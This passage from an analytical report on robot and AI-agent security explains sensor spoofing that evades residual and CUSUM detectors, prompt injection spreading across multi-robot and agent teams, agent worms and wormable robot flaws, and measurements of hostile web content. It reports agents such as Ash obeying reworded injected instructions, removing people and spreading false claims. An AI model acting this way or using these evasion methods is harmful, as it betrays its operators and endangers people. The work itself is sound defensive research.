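An attacker can also change a reading after the sensor has taken it and before the robot signs it. Shen, Geng and colleagues demonstrated this in *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026), using a real Franka robot arm with SROS2 enabled. They assumed that the owner had installed a tampered third-party software package, which ran with ordinary user rights. The package took control of the arm and replaced its reports with false ones, which SROS2 then signed and encrypted as usual. In all 100 trials, the arm made unauthorised movements while the operator's screen showed the normal task.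 The result was the same in 100 trials without SROS2.

Installing such a package is a plausible mistake. Shen and colleagues examined 4,429 ready-made ROS software images and found that those from outside the main verified publishers accounted for 10.2% of 74.7 million downloads, though they found no evidence that these images were malicious.

One proposal is to have a secure chip at the sensor sign each reading as the sensor takes it, together with a counter that prevents replays. This would stop software on the robot's main computer from forging readings. It would not stop attacks that use false light, radio signals or sound, because these corrupt the measurement before the chip signs it. It also might not help if the sensor itself were compromised. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) describes malware inside a LiDAR that an attacker can activate remotely.

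Checking that a command is authorised has a similar limitation. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* that an authorised command can still be physically unsafe, so a robot also needs the speed and collision limits applied just before commands reach the motors.

### Comparing a reading with a prediction

Shen and colleagues' attack depended on the operator having no independent sensor pointed at the arm. But most robots have several sensors that measure related things, and software can compare their readings. A drone, for instance, can use its inertial sensors to predict its position and check whether the satellite position agrees.

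The usual check is the residual test. The residual r is the difference between the measurement and the prediction, and S is its expected variance, which accounts for normal errors in both. The software calculates

score = r² / S

and rejects the measurement if the score exceeds a threshold. For a single measured quantity with normally distributed errors, honest readings score above 3.84 only 5% of the time.

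Suppose S is 1 m² and the threshold is 3.84. If a spoofer suddenly moves the satellite position by 5 metres, the reading scores 5² / 1 = 25 and the software rejects it. If the spoofer instead adds 0.5 metres at each step, the first false reading scores 0.5² / 1 = 0.25 and passes, so the software moves its estimate by 0.5 metres. The next reading is then also 0.5 metres from the prediction and passes with the same score. After ten steps the estimate is wrong by 5 metres, although no reading scored above 0.25.

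This example assumes that the estimate follows each accepted reading completely. In practice, the software usually moves it only part of the way. If it corrects the estimate by a fixed share K of each residual, the residual grows until it settles at 0.5 / K. For the same drift, ignoring noise:

| Share K | Residual settles at | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 m | 0.25 | Every reading passes |
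| 0.5 | 1 m | 1 | Every reading passes |
| 0.25 | 2 m | 4 | First rejection at step 14 |

By step 14 in the last row, the estimate is already about 5 metres off. A smaller K also makes the software slower to correct the natural drift of its inertial sensors, which is a disadvantage when there is no attack. An attacker can respond to a smaller K by spoofing more slowly.

Real systems use versions of this test. According to *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (2025), the drone autopilot PX4 scales the test score so that the limit is 1, and ignores readings that score higher. PX4 treats only prolonged rejection as a sign of spoofing or a faulty sensor. A rule like this is needed because a robot that takes ten readings a second and rejects 5% of good ones would reject a good reading about every two seconds.

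LiDAR scan matching has a comparable limit, ignoring pairs of points that are too far apart to be the same object. The moving wall in Nagata and colleagues' attack did the most damage when the distance it moved between scans was almost exactly this limit. Halving the limit also halved the most damaging speed.

*Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) notes that most defences against GPS spoofing ignore deviations of up to 10 metres because ordinary GPS errors can be that large. An undetected error of a few metres may be harmless for a single drone, but in a swarm, where each drone reacts to its neighbours' positions, a small shift in one drone can lead to a collision. For cars, Nagata and colleagues cite an estimate that an error of 0.29 metres can be enough to take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road.

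### Catching a slow drift

One reply to slow drift is to look at many residuals together. Honest errors tend to cancel out over time, while those from a steady drift all point the same way. A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total

C_new = max(0, C_old + r − k)

and raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit. The allowance k stops ordinary noise from building up. With k = 0.25 metres and a limit of 4 metres, the drift from the first example adds 0.25 at every step and sets off the alarm at step 16. The false offset is then 8 metres. A drift of 0.2 metres per step would never set it off. Lowering k would catch that drift but also cause more false alarms.

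Park and Yoo (2026), in *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*, also found that it helps to look at the whole sequence. In simulated flights, false satellite signals shifted a drone's position by 2 to 20 centimetres a second, and the autopilot's built-in checks never reacted. A monitor that analysed the sequence of residuals after the flight detected all 20 attacks at each speed, but it also raised a false alarm in one of the ten flights without an attack. With so few flights, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%, which is too wide a range to tell whether operators could tolerate the monitor in daily use. Detectors that have to collect samples first also respond late, as Panda and Guo (2025) point out in *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*.

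The second defence is to compare the suspect sensor with one that the attacker cannot influence. Nagata and colleagues' method compares the LiDAR's estimate of speed and direction with the inertial sensors' estimate, and relies on the inertial sensors alone when the two disagree. In simulation, it detected 97% of attack-induced errors, and 96% of its alarms were correct. It works best against sudden errors, and a robot can't rely on inertial sensors alone for long because their errors accumulate.

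A reference has to be independent of the particular attack. Drones in a swarm can check their satellite positions against the distances they measure between one another by radio. If a spoofer moves every position by the same amount b, the difference between drones i and j becomes

(z_i + b) − (z_j + b) = z_i − z_j

and the check finds nothing wrong. One detector of this type, which Park and Yoo reproduced, flagged only 1.7% of such attacks, less than its 5% false-alarm rate.

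A fixed radio beacon or a camera that recognises landmarks can reveal the shift because it gives a position without using satellites, but its own errors limit which shifts can be detected. For one such detector, Park and Yoo measured the slowest detectable drift as about 2.66γ + 1.3 centimetres a second, where γ is the rate at which the reference itself can drift. If γ is 1, an attacker can stay just under 4 centimetres a second and move the drones more than 2 metres a minute unnoticed. The formula applies to their settings and to steady drifts. An attacker who started slowly and sped up later delayed detection by a factor of 5.7.

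Some reference sensors are not fully independent of the sensors they check. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) describes GPS spoofing that also corrupted an aircraft's inertial reference system, which takes periodic corrections from GPS. *Neutralization of IMU-Based GPS Spoofing Detection using external IMU sensor* (2025) reports that an attacker who attaches a device to the vehicle can use feedback on the vehicle's motion to keep the residual low. An attacker can also deceive two sensors at once, as *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes for a camera and a LiDAR.

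Another check looks for signs of the transmitter rather than for a wrong position. Satellites are about 20,000 kilometres away, so the geometry of their signals is almost the same for neighbouring drones. A spoofer a few kilometres away produces measurable differences from one drone to the next, however slowly the false position moves. In simulations for *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026), a test for these differences caught a slow takeover within a minute in 96 to 100% of cases. The simulations covered only one rate of drift, and the method needs several drones.

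Sensors can disagree without an attack. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) uses mirrors to add or remove objects in a LiDAR's view without the attacker needing a laser, and ordinary reflective surfaces can have similar effects. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *From bits to atoms* that an attacker's laser pulse and a chance reflection can cause the same failure. An attacker could easily halt a robot that stopped at every mismatch, or mislead one that always trusted the same sensor.

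An alarm also leaves the robot without a reliable position. Park and Yoo therefore combined the measured distances between drones with the positions of a few that carried a trusted reference. When satellite positioning had drifted by about 10 metres, they recovered the positions of the other drones with a median error of 0.39 metres. This test was also in simulation, and the method fails if an attacker controls most of the references.

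## How does one poisoned input spread to other agents and robots?

Drones in a swarm use one another's measurements to correct their positions, and teams of AI agents similarly share observations and plans. An attacker who corrupts one drone or agent can therefore change what the others do, even if they never receive the hostile data directly.

A poisoned input can spread by four main routes. An agent can pass the corruption on in a message or store it in a memory that other agents read. If one model call plans for a whole team, hostile text from one robot enters the prompt that decides every robot's next action. Agents and robots may also run the same software from one supplier or marketplace, so an attack that works on one works on the rest.

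### One model call for a whole team

In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) tested the shared model call using LLaMAR, which plans household tasks for several robots. In the version they used, a planner divides the task into subtasks, an actor chooses the robots' next actions, and a verifier judges which subtasks are complete. The actor's prompt lists every robot's observations in a fixed order, and the actor replies with one action for each robot.

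GPT-4o-mini controlled the robots, which had 30 steps to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge in a simulated kitchen. The researchers added hostile text either to the task instruction or to a robot's observations, as though the robot had read a printed notice. LLaMAR cannot read text in images, so they inserted the words directly. A real notice would probably work less often.

They tried five framings and two harmful goals. The first goal was to break a mug and an egg. The second was to pick up a knife, open the microwave, put the knife inside and close the door. Their attack success rate is the share of these steps that the robot completed, so a robot that broke only the mug scored 50%. These are the results for a single robot and the first goal, with ten runs per row, half of them through each channel:

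| Hostile text | Harmful steps completed | Food put away | Whole task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77% | 7 of 10 |
| Plain command | 35% | 73% | 7 of 10 |
| Claimed system override | 50% | 0% | 0 of 10 |
| Notice that the objects are contaminated | 65% | 37% | 2 of 10 |
| False report of a leaking fridge | 10% | 0% | 0 of 10 |
| Command written like robot code | 65% | 50% | 3 of 10 |

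The false report rarely made the robot do what the attacker asked, but it stopped all useful work. Some damage was permanent. In another task that required putting the mug away, the robot broke the mug first in 19 of 20 runs.

Across the three framings tested with both goals, the average success rate of attacks through observations fell from 63% for the mug and egg goal to 15% for the knife goal. The rate for attacks through the task instruction fell only from 57% to 45%. Nagaraja and colleagues explain that observations reach only the actor, while the planner keeps issuing legitimate subtasks. This explanation is incomplete, because the planner did turn hostile observations into subtasks in their later tests.

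### Robots with clean inputs

The researchers then put the contamination notice into the observations of just one robot in a team. The actor's prompt always listed Alice first, then Bob, then Charlie. Each row covers five runs:

| Team | Robot with hostile text | Clean robots that took harmful actions | Whole task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two robots | None | – | 2 of 5 |
| Two robots | Alice | Bob in 5 runs | 3 of 5 |
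| Two robots | Bob | None | 0 of 5 |
| Three robots | None | – | 2 of 5 |
| Three robots | Alice | Bob in 3 runs, Charlie in 3 | 2 of 5 |
| Three robots | Charlie | None | 4 of 5 |

When the notice appeared in Alice's observations, the model gave most of the harmful work in the two-robot team to Bob, who averaged 2.0 harmful actions per run, compared with 0.6 for Alice. Alice mostly kept working on the food. An investigator who looked only at the robots' actions would suspect the wrong robot's inputs. In 13 of the 30 team runs with hostile text, the robots completed both the harmful goal and the whole task, so a check that the food was in the fridge would have passed.

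Nagaraja and colleagues conclude that corruption spreads only to robots listed later in the prompt. They argue that the model has already chosen Alice's action before it reads Bob's hostile text. This cannot be the reason, because a language model processes its whole prompt before it generates any of its reply. The model may have tended to give more work to the later robots. When both robots received the notice, Bob averaged 7.2 harmful actions and Alice 2.4. Because the order never changed, the experiment cannot separate the effect of a robot's place in the prompt from that of its name or its location in the kitchen. The paper's advice to list robots with untrusted inputs last still needs to be tested with the order changed.

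### Separate calls for each robot

As a defence, the researchers gave each robot its own actor call, containing only that robot's observations. The robots still shared the planner, verifier, subtask list and memory. When Alice's observations contained the hostile notice, Bob took harmful actions in three of five runs with a shared call and in none of five with separate calls. In five runs with a team of three, Bob and Charlie also took no harmful actions. Alice still followed the notice, so the team completed 50% of the harmful steps, down from 90%. When both robots received the notice, separate calls did not protect Bob.

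The shared planner still gave Bob harmful subtasks in three of the five runs, but Bob followed the original task instruction instead. The researchers then tried twelve rewordings to get past the defence. Eleven were tried once each and failed. The twelfth presented breaking the egg as a way to protect the food Bob was carrying. This story entered the shared memory in all five runs and appeared in Bob's stated reasoning in four. Bob broke the egg once, after finishing the assigned task. Stopping each robot when its task is complete would remove that opportunity. Separate memories would block the route, but the robots could no longer share what they learned about the kitchen. The researchers tested neither change.

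Five runs per condition are too few to estimate rates. The shared call corrupted Bob in all five runs of one batch and in three of five in a repeat batch, while separate calls corrupted him in none of five. The difference between three of five and none of five could easily be chance (p = 0.17 by Fisher's exact test). Combining both shared-call batches gives eight of ten against none of five, which is much harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.007). But five runs without a failure do not show that separate calls always protect Bob.

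GPT-4o-mini is also a small model from 2024, so these percentages are weak evidence about current planners. The stronger argument for separate calls is that a model planning Bob's action without receiving Alice's observations cannot act on them directly, whatever its age or size. The model's behaviour matters again once the robots share a memory or exchange messages.

### Messages between robots

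In *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), each simulated robot had its own language model and coordinated with the others by text. The attacker could talk to only one robot. Of 832 unsafe events, 61.5% followed a message forwarded by another robot, and 10.3% occurred at least five hops from the attacker.

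Using a newer model reduced the spread only slightly. In a warehouse patrol, GPT-5.1 scored 0.62 on the researchers' 0-to-1 measure of spread, compared with 0.69 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though GPT-5.1 scored 100 out of 100 on their test of resistance to harmful prompts. The attack could retry robots that had not yet complied, so these results apply to a persistent attacker.

The same group extended the work to teams with a central planner in *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which compared an outsider who talks to one robot with an attacker who controls one. The average strength of the spread, measured on a different scale that can exceed 1, was 0.48 for the outsider and 0.62 for the attacker who controlled a robot. Unsafe claims led to unsafe actions with and without a central planner. The results don't show which arrangement is safer, because the teams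 without a planner did different tasks.

### Is a compromised colleague more persuasive than a bad tool result?

Software agents show a similar difference between insiders and outsiders. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2025), in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors*, built BAD-ACTS, a benchmark with 238 harmful actions and five simulated teams, including a travel agency and a small software company. In one attack, a compromised agent kept its normal role while trying to manipulate the others. In another, a tool returned a fixed hostile instruction. The overall attack success rates were:

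| Model | Compromised agent | Corrupted tool result |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 81.7% | 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 70.8% | 59.4% |
| Llama 8B | 67.6% | 27.5% |
| Mistral | 58.7% | 37.7% |
| Command-R | 48.6% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3 | 40.1% | 37.6% |

The comparison gives the compromised agent two advantages over text planted in a tool's output. Nöther and colleagues let each agent in a team play the attacker in turn and counted a success if any of them achieved the harmful action. The compromised agent could also adapt its argument to the conversation, while the tool's text never changed. Even so, tool attacks succeeded more often for four of the six models in the personal assistant team. Qwen3, for example, performed the harmful action in 73.5% of tool attacks and 20.4% of attacks by a compromised agent. The results show that an attacker who can hold a conversation is usually more dangerous than one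 planted sentence, but not that agents trust another agent's message more than a tool's output.

### Agents in a live deployment

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, reports spread between agents outside a benchmark. In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead six OpenClaw agents that had email, persistent memory, shell access and Discord accounts.

One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to save a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added hostile instructions. Ash initially refused about half of them but complied after the researcher reworded them. It removed people from the server and emailed another agent to try to get that agent to shut down. Ash also sent the link to an agent called Jarvis without being asked. The poisoned document therefore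 reached a second agent, but Shapira and colleagues do not describe Jarvis acting on it.

In a later test, a researcher impersonated Ash's owner and asked Ash to spread a false and defamatory warning. Ash emailed it to everyone on its contact list and to others. But an agent refused to broadcast a disguised injection to other agents in any of several formats. The study gives examples but doesn't measure how often these behaviors occur, and its set-up went against OpenClaw's advice not to give untrusted people access to an agent's chat channels.

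### Shared software and a shared flaw

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) traces self-spreading prompts back to Morris II, an earlier attack on AI applications. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a more persistent version for OpenClaw. An infected agent writes the attack into a configuration file that loads in every session, then passes it on through a web link, copied text or a recommended package from OpenClaw's skill marketplace.

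In 2,250 trials on isolated networks, the attack succeeded 63% of the time overall and 82% of the time through the marketplace. It travelled up to five hops, although copied text degraded as models paraphrased it. A link or package doesn't degrade this way because every agent downloads the same original.

The number of agents that each infected agent contacts matters as much as the success rate. If each contact succeeded independently 63% of the time, an attack passed from one agent to the next would complete five hops only about 10% of the time (0.63⁵), but an infected agent that posted to ten others would infect about six of them straight away. OpenClaw's sandbox stopped the attack completely, but none of the public configurations examined had the necessary controls switched on.

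Robots can also infect one another through a conventional software flaw. In September 2025, Makris and Finisterre disclosed one in Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids (*Unitree Robot BLE Service Command Injection Analysis*). These robots accept Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth. Their software pasted the network name and password into a system command without checking them, so an attacker could insert a command. The robots also all used the same built-in encryption key, so anyone who knew it could send the settings.

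The attacker's command ran with full control of the robot. Makris and Finisterre called the flaw "completely wormable" because an infected robot could search for others within Bluetooth range and attack them without human help. Their published exploit ran from a computer or a phone, and they inferred that it could spread between robots. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) quotes Makris warning that an attacker could also block new firmware, the usual repair. Unitree announced on 29 September that it had completed most of the fixes, but AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) records that, as of 7 October, recent updates still did not address this flaw.

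In 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme used different flaws in the G1 to test robot-to-robot spread on two robots in the same room (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*). Unitree's cloud service had been giving a robot's key to any logged-in user, even one who didn't own the robot. Unitree fixed this over the summer. The remaining flaws were in the firmware, and The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported that no fixed version had been confirmed when Laflamme published on 27 August.

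### Limiting the reach of one compromised member

Giving every robot its own key limits what an attacker can do with a stolen one, as long as the service holding the keys checks who is asking for them. Messages need a similar check. Liu and colleagues argue that a robot receiving a claim should check who made it, whether the sender has the authority to make it, and whether independent evidence supports it. *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* describes a gate that checks each claim's source and evidence before other robots can reuse it. The gate cut the rate of violations by slightly less than half, from 70.0% to 36.6%.

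Another option is a quorum, which requires several agents to agree before the team acts. The agents need separate sources, because five robots repeating one robot's claim provide only one piece of evidence. Two agents in *Agents of Chaos* failed to use a separate source when an email claimed that an impostor controlled their owner's Discord account. They correctly rejected the email, but they confirmed their decision by asking that same account and then reassured each other.

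A team of agents can also include one that reads all messages and stops the task if it detects manipulation. In BAD-ACTS, Nöther and colleagues found that such a monitor reduced successful attacks by 63% for Mistral but only 27% for GPT-4.1, without noticeably reducing the quality of ordinary work. Cutting communication between agents, by contrast, would also stop useful warnings. In Shapira and colleagues' deployment, an agent called Doug noticed that a researcher was probing its files and those of another agent, Mira, and warned Mira. Mira said it would refuse such requests in future, but the researchers found no lasting record of this in its memory files.

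## How large is the threat surface?

A system's threat surface is the set of points where an attacker can put data into it, together with the access each point requires. People also use the phrase to mean the amount of hostile data already in circulation, or the chance that some of it will eventually fool an agent. The three need different evidence, because a robot can have many entry points that nobody is attacking, and an agent that reads only email can receive hostile messages every day.

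### Six crossings in one robot

Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, counted the entry points of a ground robot that relies on other computers for most of its planning. The robot sends sensor data over a wireless link to an edge server, a nearby computer that keeps track of the task. The server writes prompts for a language model in the cloud, turns the model's plans into commands and sends them to the robot. A separate camera gives the server a wider view of the workspace, and outside services supply information such as maps and weather.

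The researchers drew one trust boundary around the edge server and another around the robot. Data crosses them in six places:

| Crossing | What passes | Examples of a way in |
|---|---|---|
| User and edge server | Tasks in, status reports out | Type a hostile task, or use a stolen login |
| Edge server and cloud model | Prompts out, plans back | Alter the traffic, or redirect it to a false model |
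| External camera to edge server | Video | Put text in view, or replace the video feed |
| Outside services | Tool results, sent to the edge server or the cloud model | Control a service that either of them queries |
| Edge server and robot | Commands out, sensor data and status back | Interfere with the wireless link |
| Robot and surroundings | Movement out, observations in | Put up a sign, or falsify a sensor's signal |

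They checked each crossing against STRIDE, a standard list of six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Ordinary hacking, attacks on perception and prompt injection could often occur at the same crossing. On the wireless link, for example, an attacker could alter a command on its way to the robot, and hostile text from a sign could travel back in the robot's camera data.

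Nagaraja and colleagues then traced three attacks from entry to the robot's movement. In the shortest, a malicious user types a task that contains a hostile order, and the interface checks only its format. The server adds the scene description and the safety rules, and the cloud model returns an unsafe plan. The server checks the plan's syntax and sends the commands to the robot. Nothing between the user and the motors independently checks whether the plan is safe, so safety depends entirely on the model's training, and the attacker wrote the order to defeat that training.

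In the camera attack, the attacker places text in view of the external camera. Vision software on the server converts the image into a written description, which goes into the prompt. The model may then treat the attacker's words as an order, because the system has no check that stops text from the scene from gaining the authority of a user's instruction.

In the third attack, the cloud model makes a tool call while planning, querying an outside service that the attacker controls. The service returns a false site policy that suspends obstacle avoidance. The call happens inside the model provider's infrastructure, so the edge server receives only the finished plan, with no record of the call and no way to inspect its result.

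All three attacks end with the robot carrying out a plan that the cloud model returns and the edge server converts into commands. A safety check on the plan at the edge server would therefore apply to all three. But the check would need its own source of information about the scene, because the camera attack corrupts the description the server already has.

Nagaraja and colleagues based each attack on published demonstrations but did not run any of them on a robot. The count of six crossings is specific to this design. Running the language model on the robot itself would merge two of them, and a team of robots would add new ones between its members. The analysis also leaves out poisoned training data and tampered models.

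### Twelve surfaces, and where research is thin

Liu and colleagues, who classify attacks by the first trust boundary that the attacker compromises, distinguish twelve surfaces across robots built on large pretrained models. Their list is longer partly because it includes the training supply chain and internal steps such as the model's reasoning. They collected 58 records of attacks and 61 of defences up to 15 August 2026 and counted how many involved each surface:

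| Surface | Attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Models, training data and supply chain | 16 | 12 |
| User instructions | 15 | 8 |
| Context, memory and retrieved documents | 2 | 2 |
| Signs and other meaningful objects in the scene | 10 | 5 |
| Cameras, microphones and other sensors | 29 | 20 |
| World state and the robot's own position | 4 | 8 |
| Reasoning and internal representations | 12 | 10 |
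| Task planning and goals | 17 | 22 |
| Actions, code, tools and skills | 29 | 46 |
| Middleware, networks and outside services | 6 | 2 |
| Messages between agents or robots | 4 | 4 |
| Execution control and availability | 5 | 18 |

The attack column adds up to 149, so the average study appears under two or three surfaces. An attack is counted under the part of the system where it enters and also under the parts it affects later. For example, RoboPAIR, an automated search for prompts that make robots misbehave, enters through the user's instructions but also counts under planning and actions. Some of the 29 attacks in the row for actions, code and tools therefore entered elsewhere.

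Research is thinnest on memory, middleware and messages between robots. The gap on memory is partly due to the survey's scope, since attacks such as MemGhost and PoisonedRAG targeted software agents and retrieval systems, not robots. A robot with a similar memory would probably have the same weakness. World state, the robot's description of its surroundings, is unusual in having twice as many defences as attacks. Many safety checks rely on it, but few studies examine how an attacker might corrupt it directly.

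Three quarters of the defences involve the action interface. A check there may stop a dangerous movement without detecting the false memory or forged message that led to it, so the same data can cause trouble again.

Liu and colleagues warn against reading these counts as a measure of risk, because vision-language-action models are a popular research subject and attacks on images and movements are relatively easy to measure. Of the survey's 58 attack records, 30 are from 2026. This is evidence that the research field is growing fast, but it does not measure how often anyone attacks a robot outside a laboratory.

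The number twelve also depends on how finely researchers divide a system. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that work through a computer's command line, also tracks twelve types of surface, but it involves no robot and the matching totals are a coincidence. A designer can learn more from what the entry points are and the access each one requires than from how many there are.

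### How much hostile text is on the web?

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. The addresses made up about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. After reviewing the matches, the researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. More than half of the original matches were false alarms, such as tutorials about prompt injection.

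Site operators had placed 81% of the confirmed injections on their own pages, while only 1.8% were in comments and other user posts. The researchers added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines and sorted the combined 15,387 injections by purpose. Of these, 8,469 were instructions to produce corrupted output such as random numbers, often to disrupt programs that copy a site's content. Another 157 contained commands, including some to delete files or databases, and 13 were meant to extract secrets or a model's hidden instructions.

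The page count is a lower bound because a phrase search misses unfamiliar wordings, other languages and text inside images. Common Crawl also under-represents pages behind a login, and it would miss text that a server shows only to AI agents.

But an agent will not necessarily read an injection that is on a site. About half of the combined total were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends with a page. An agent that works only from the page's text or HTML never receives them.

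Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had also saved a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection. This suggests that much of what the crawl found is standing site policy rather than a sudden wave of attacks.

In *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026), Google reported that it scanned several Common Crawl snapshots and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Google does not give the underlying counts, so the increase could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Most of the injections it found looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, and it did not see significant numbers of advanced attacks. Google has a commercial interest in the subject because it develops AI agents and used the same article to describe how it protects them.

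Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, took a more alarming view in *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026). It catalogued 22 techniques that it had observed on websites and concluded that attackers were actively using prompt injection. One example was a scam advertisement with hidden text telling AI ad checkers to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad checker. Its catalogue is good evidence that attackers are trying, but not that they are succeeding. Palo Alto Networks also sells products meant to stop such attacks. Khodayari and colleagues point out that neither Google nor Unit 42 estimated how common injections are on the web as a whole.

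In Check Point's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), detections of long malicious payloads rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of observed prompts in May. That is more than a thousand times the share of affected pages in the crawl, but the two figures measure different things, since Check Point counted detections by its own security product and Khodayari and colleagues counted public pages.

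Check Point, which sells the detector, treats long payloads as a sign of attacks that arrive through documents and web pages. This is plausible, but length is indirect evidence. New customers or a change to the detector could also have contributed to the rise. The 1% figure is particularly sensitive to false positives, because a detector that wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in a hundred would produce that figure even if there were no attacks.

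The share of web pages that are hostile is also a poor guide to how often an agent will read one, because agents do not choose pages at random. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns, discovered by the security company Zscaler, in which the attackers first pushed their sites high up the search results. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam. An agent looking for that documentation might find the hostile page on its first search, even if such pages are rare overall.

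It is unclear how organised these attackers are. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. However, neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

### How many servers and agents can an attacker reach?

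*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted MCP servers, which connect agents to outside tools. The researchers contacted 28,715 candidates found through two search engines and confirmed 7,973 live servers, of which 3,233 (40.55%) let anyone use their tools without authentication. Most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to more than 5,000 internal company records, including customers' names and addresses.

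*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) cites a much larger estimate from Censys, an internet-scanning company, of over 21,000 public MCP endpoints in May 2026. In a separate search, Padilla confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 of them. The set of servers also changes quickly. Of 464 confirmed in one run, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. Some of the difference between the totals must therefore come from timing, and some from the sources searched and the evidence required to count a server as live.

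Padilla also reports that 91.8% of the tested servers lacked OAuth, a standard system for granting access to online accounts. The share open to everyone could be smaller, because servers without OAuth can restrict access in other ways. In the data from Zhou and colleagues, about 70% of servers had no OAuth, but roughly two in five of those required a fixed key or token instead. Padilla, a security researcher, released the testing tool along with the paper, so wider concern about MCP servers would bring the tool more attention.

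An open server mainly endangers its owner, because strangers can use its tools and read its data. If strangers can also change what the server returns, for example by editing a record that an agent will later read, they can attack other people's agents through it. The scans do not show how many of the open servers allow this. They also miss MCP servers that run on a user's own computer. An attacker cannot contact these servers over the internet, but the servers can still pass hostile documents to an agent.

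None of these studies counts agents. To estimate how many agents an attacker could reach, researchers would need to know how many read outside content, what they read and what permissions they have. The companies that run the agents have most of that information.

### From one attempt to many

Even a low success rate can become a serious risk if an agent meets enough hostile items. Suppose each item succeeds with probability p. The chance that one fails is 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

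1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An agent that has a p = 0.5% chance of falling for each attack and faces n = 200 independent attacks has a 63% chance of falling for at least one.

A p of 0.5% is realistic for crude attacks. When Khodayari and colleagues asked models to summarise pages containing injections from their collection, the commercial closed models followed the injected text in 5 of 800 tests, or 0.6%. Purpose-built attacks can succeed much more often. In tests without added defences, Nguyen and colleagues recorded average success rates from 3.2% to 41.9%, depending on the model. For five independent attempts, the formula gives a 15% chance of at least one success at the lower rate and 93% at the higher one.

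The value of n is just as uncertain. At the rate found in the crawl, an agent that read 1,000 random pages a day would need about 68 years to encounter 200 pages with injections. But an attacker who knows a user's email address could send 200 messages in an afternoon. For a targeted user, n depends mostly on how many messages the attacker is willing to send and on any limits the mail system imposes.

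The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts are correlated. In the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, 54 templates account for 95% of the total, and Unit 42's scam advertisement contained 24 attempts on a single page. A template that fails against a model today will probably fail against it tomorrow, and against other copies of the same model.

In Dorzhiev's tests of a robot firewall, reworded attacks got through in 10.2% of trials, but only two of the 19 rewordings ever worked. Thirty independent attempts at that average rate would succeed at least once 96% of the time, but an attacker who picked one rewording at random and repeated it 30 times would have had only about an 11% chance of getting through.

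The same thing happens to the 63% figure if some agents are more susceptible than others. In each row below, the average success rate is still 0.5% and each agent meets 200 hostile items:

| How susceptibility varies | Chance that a randomly chosen agent falls at least once |
|---|---|
| Every agent falls for 0.5% of items | 63% |
| Half fall for 1%, the rest for none | 43% |
| One in ten falls for 5%, the rest for none | 10% |
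| One in 200 falls for every item, the rest for none | 0.5% |

Every row has the same expected number of successful attacks, one per agent. Correlation concentrates those successes in fewer agents, which lowers the chance that any particular agent is affected. This is of little help to a company that runs thousands of identical copies of an agent, because an attack that exploits a weakness they share is likely to work on all of them.

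Attackers can also exploit the variation by trying different wordings instead of repeating one. Trying each of Dorzhiev's 19 rewordings once would almost certainly have succeeded, because one of them worked in all 30 of its trials. The formula gives only 87% for 19 attempts at the average rate. An attacker who learned from each failure could do better still. The real risk could therefore be higher or lower than 63%.

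Nguyen and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on whether risk accumulates over the steps of a single task. For a given model, attacks were no more likely to succeed in tasks that normally take more steps. If every extra step gave the attacker another independent chance, longer tasks should have been more vulnerable. The test isn't decisive, because an extra step doesn't always expose the agent to the hostile text again.

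### Which of these figures is reliable?

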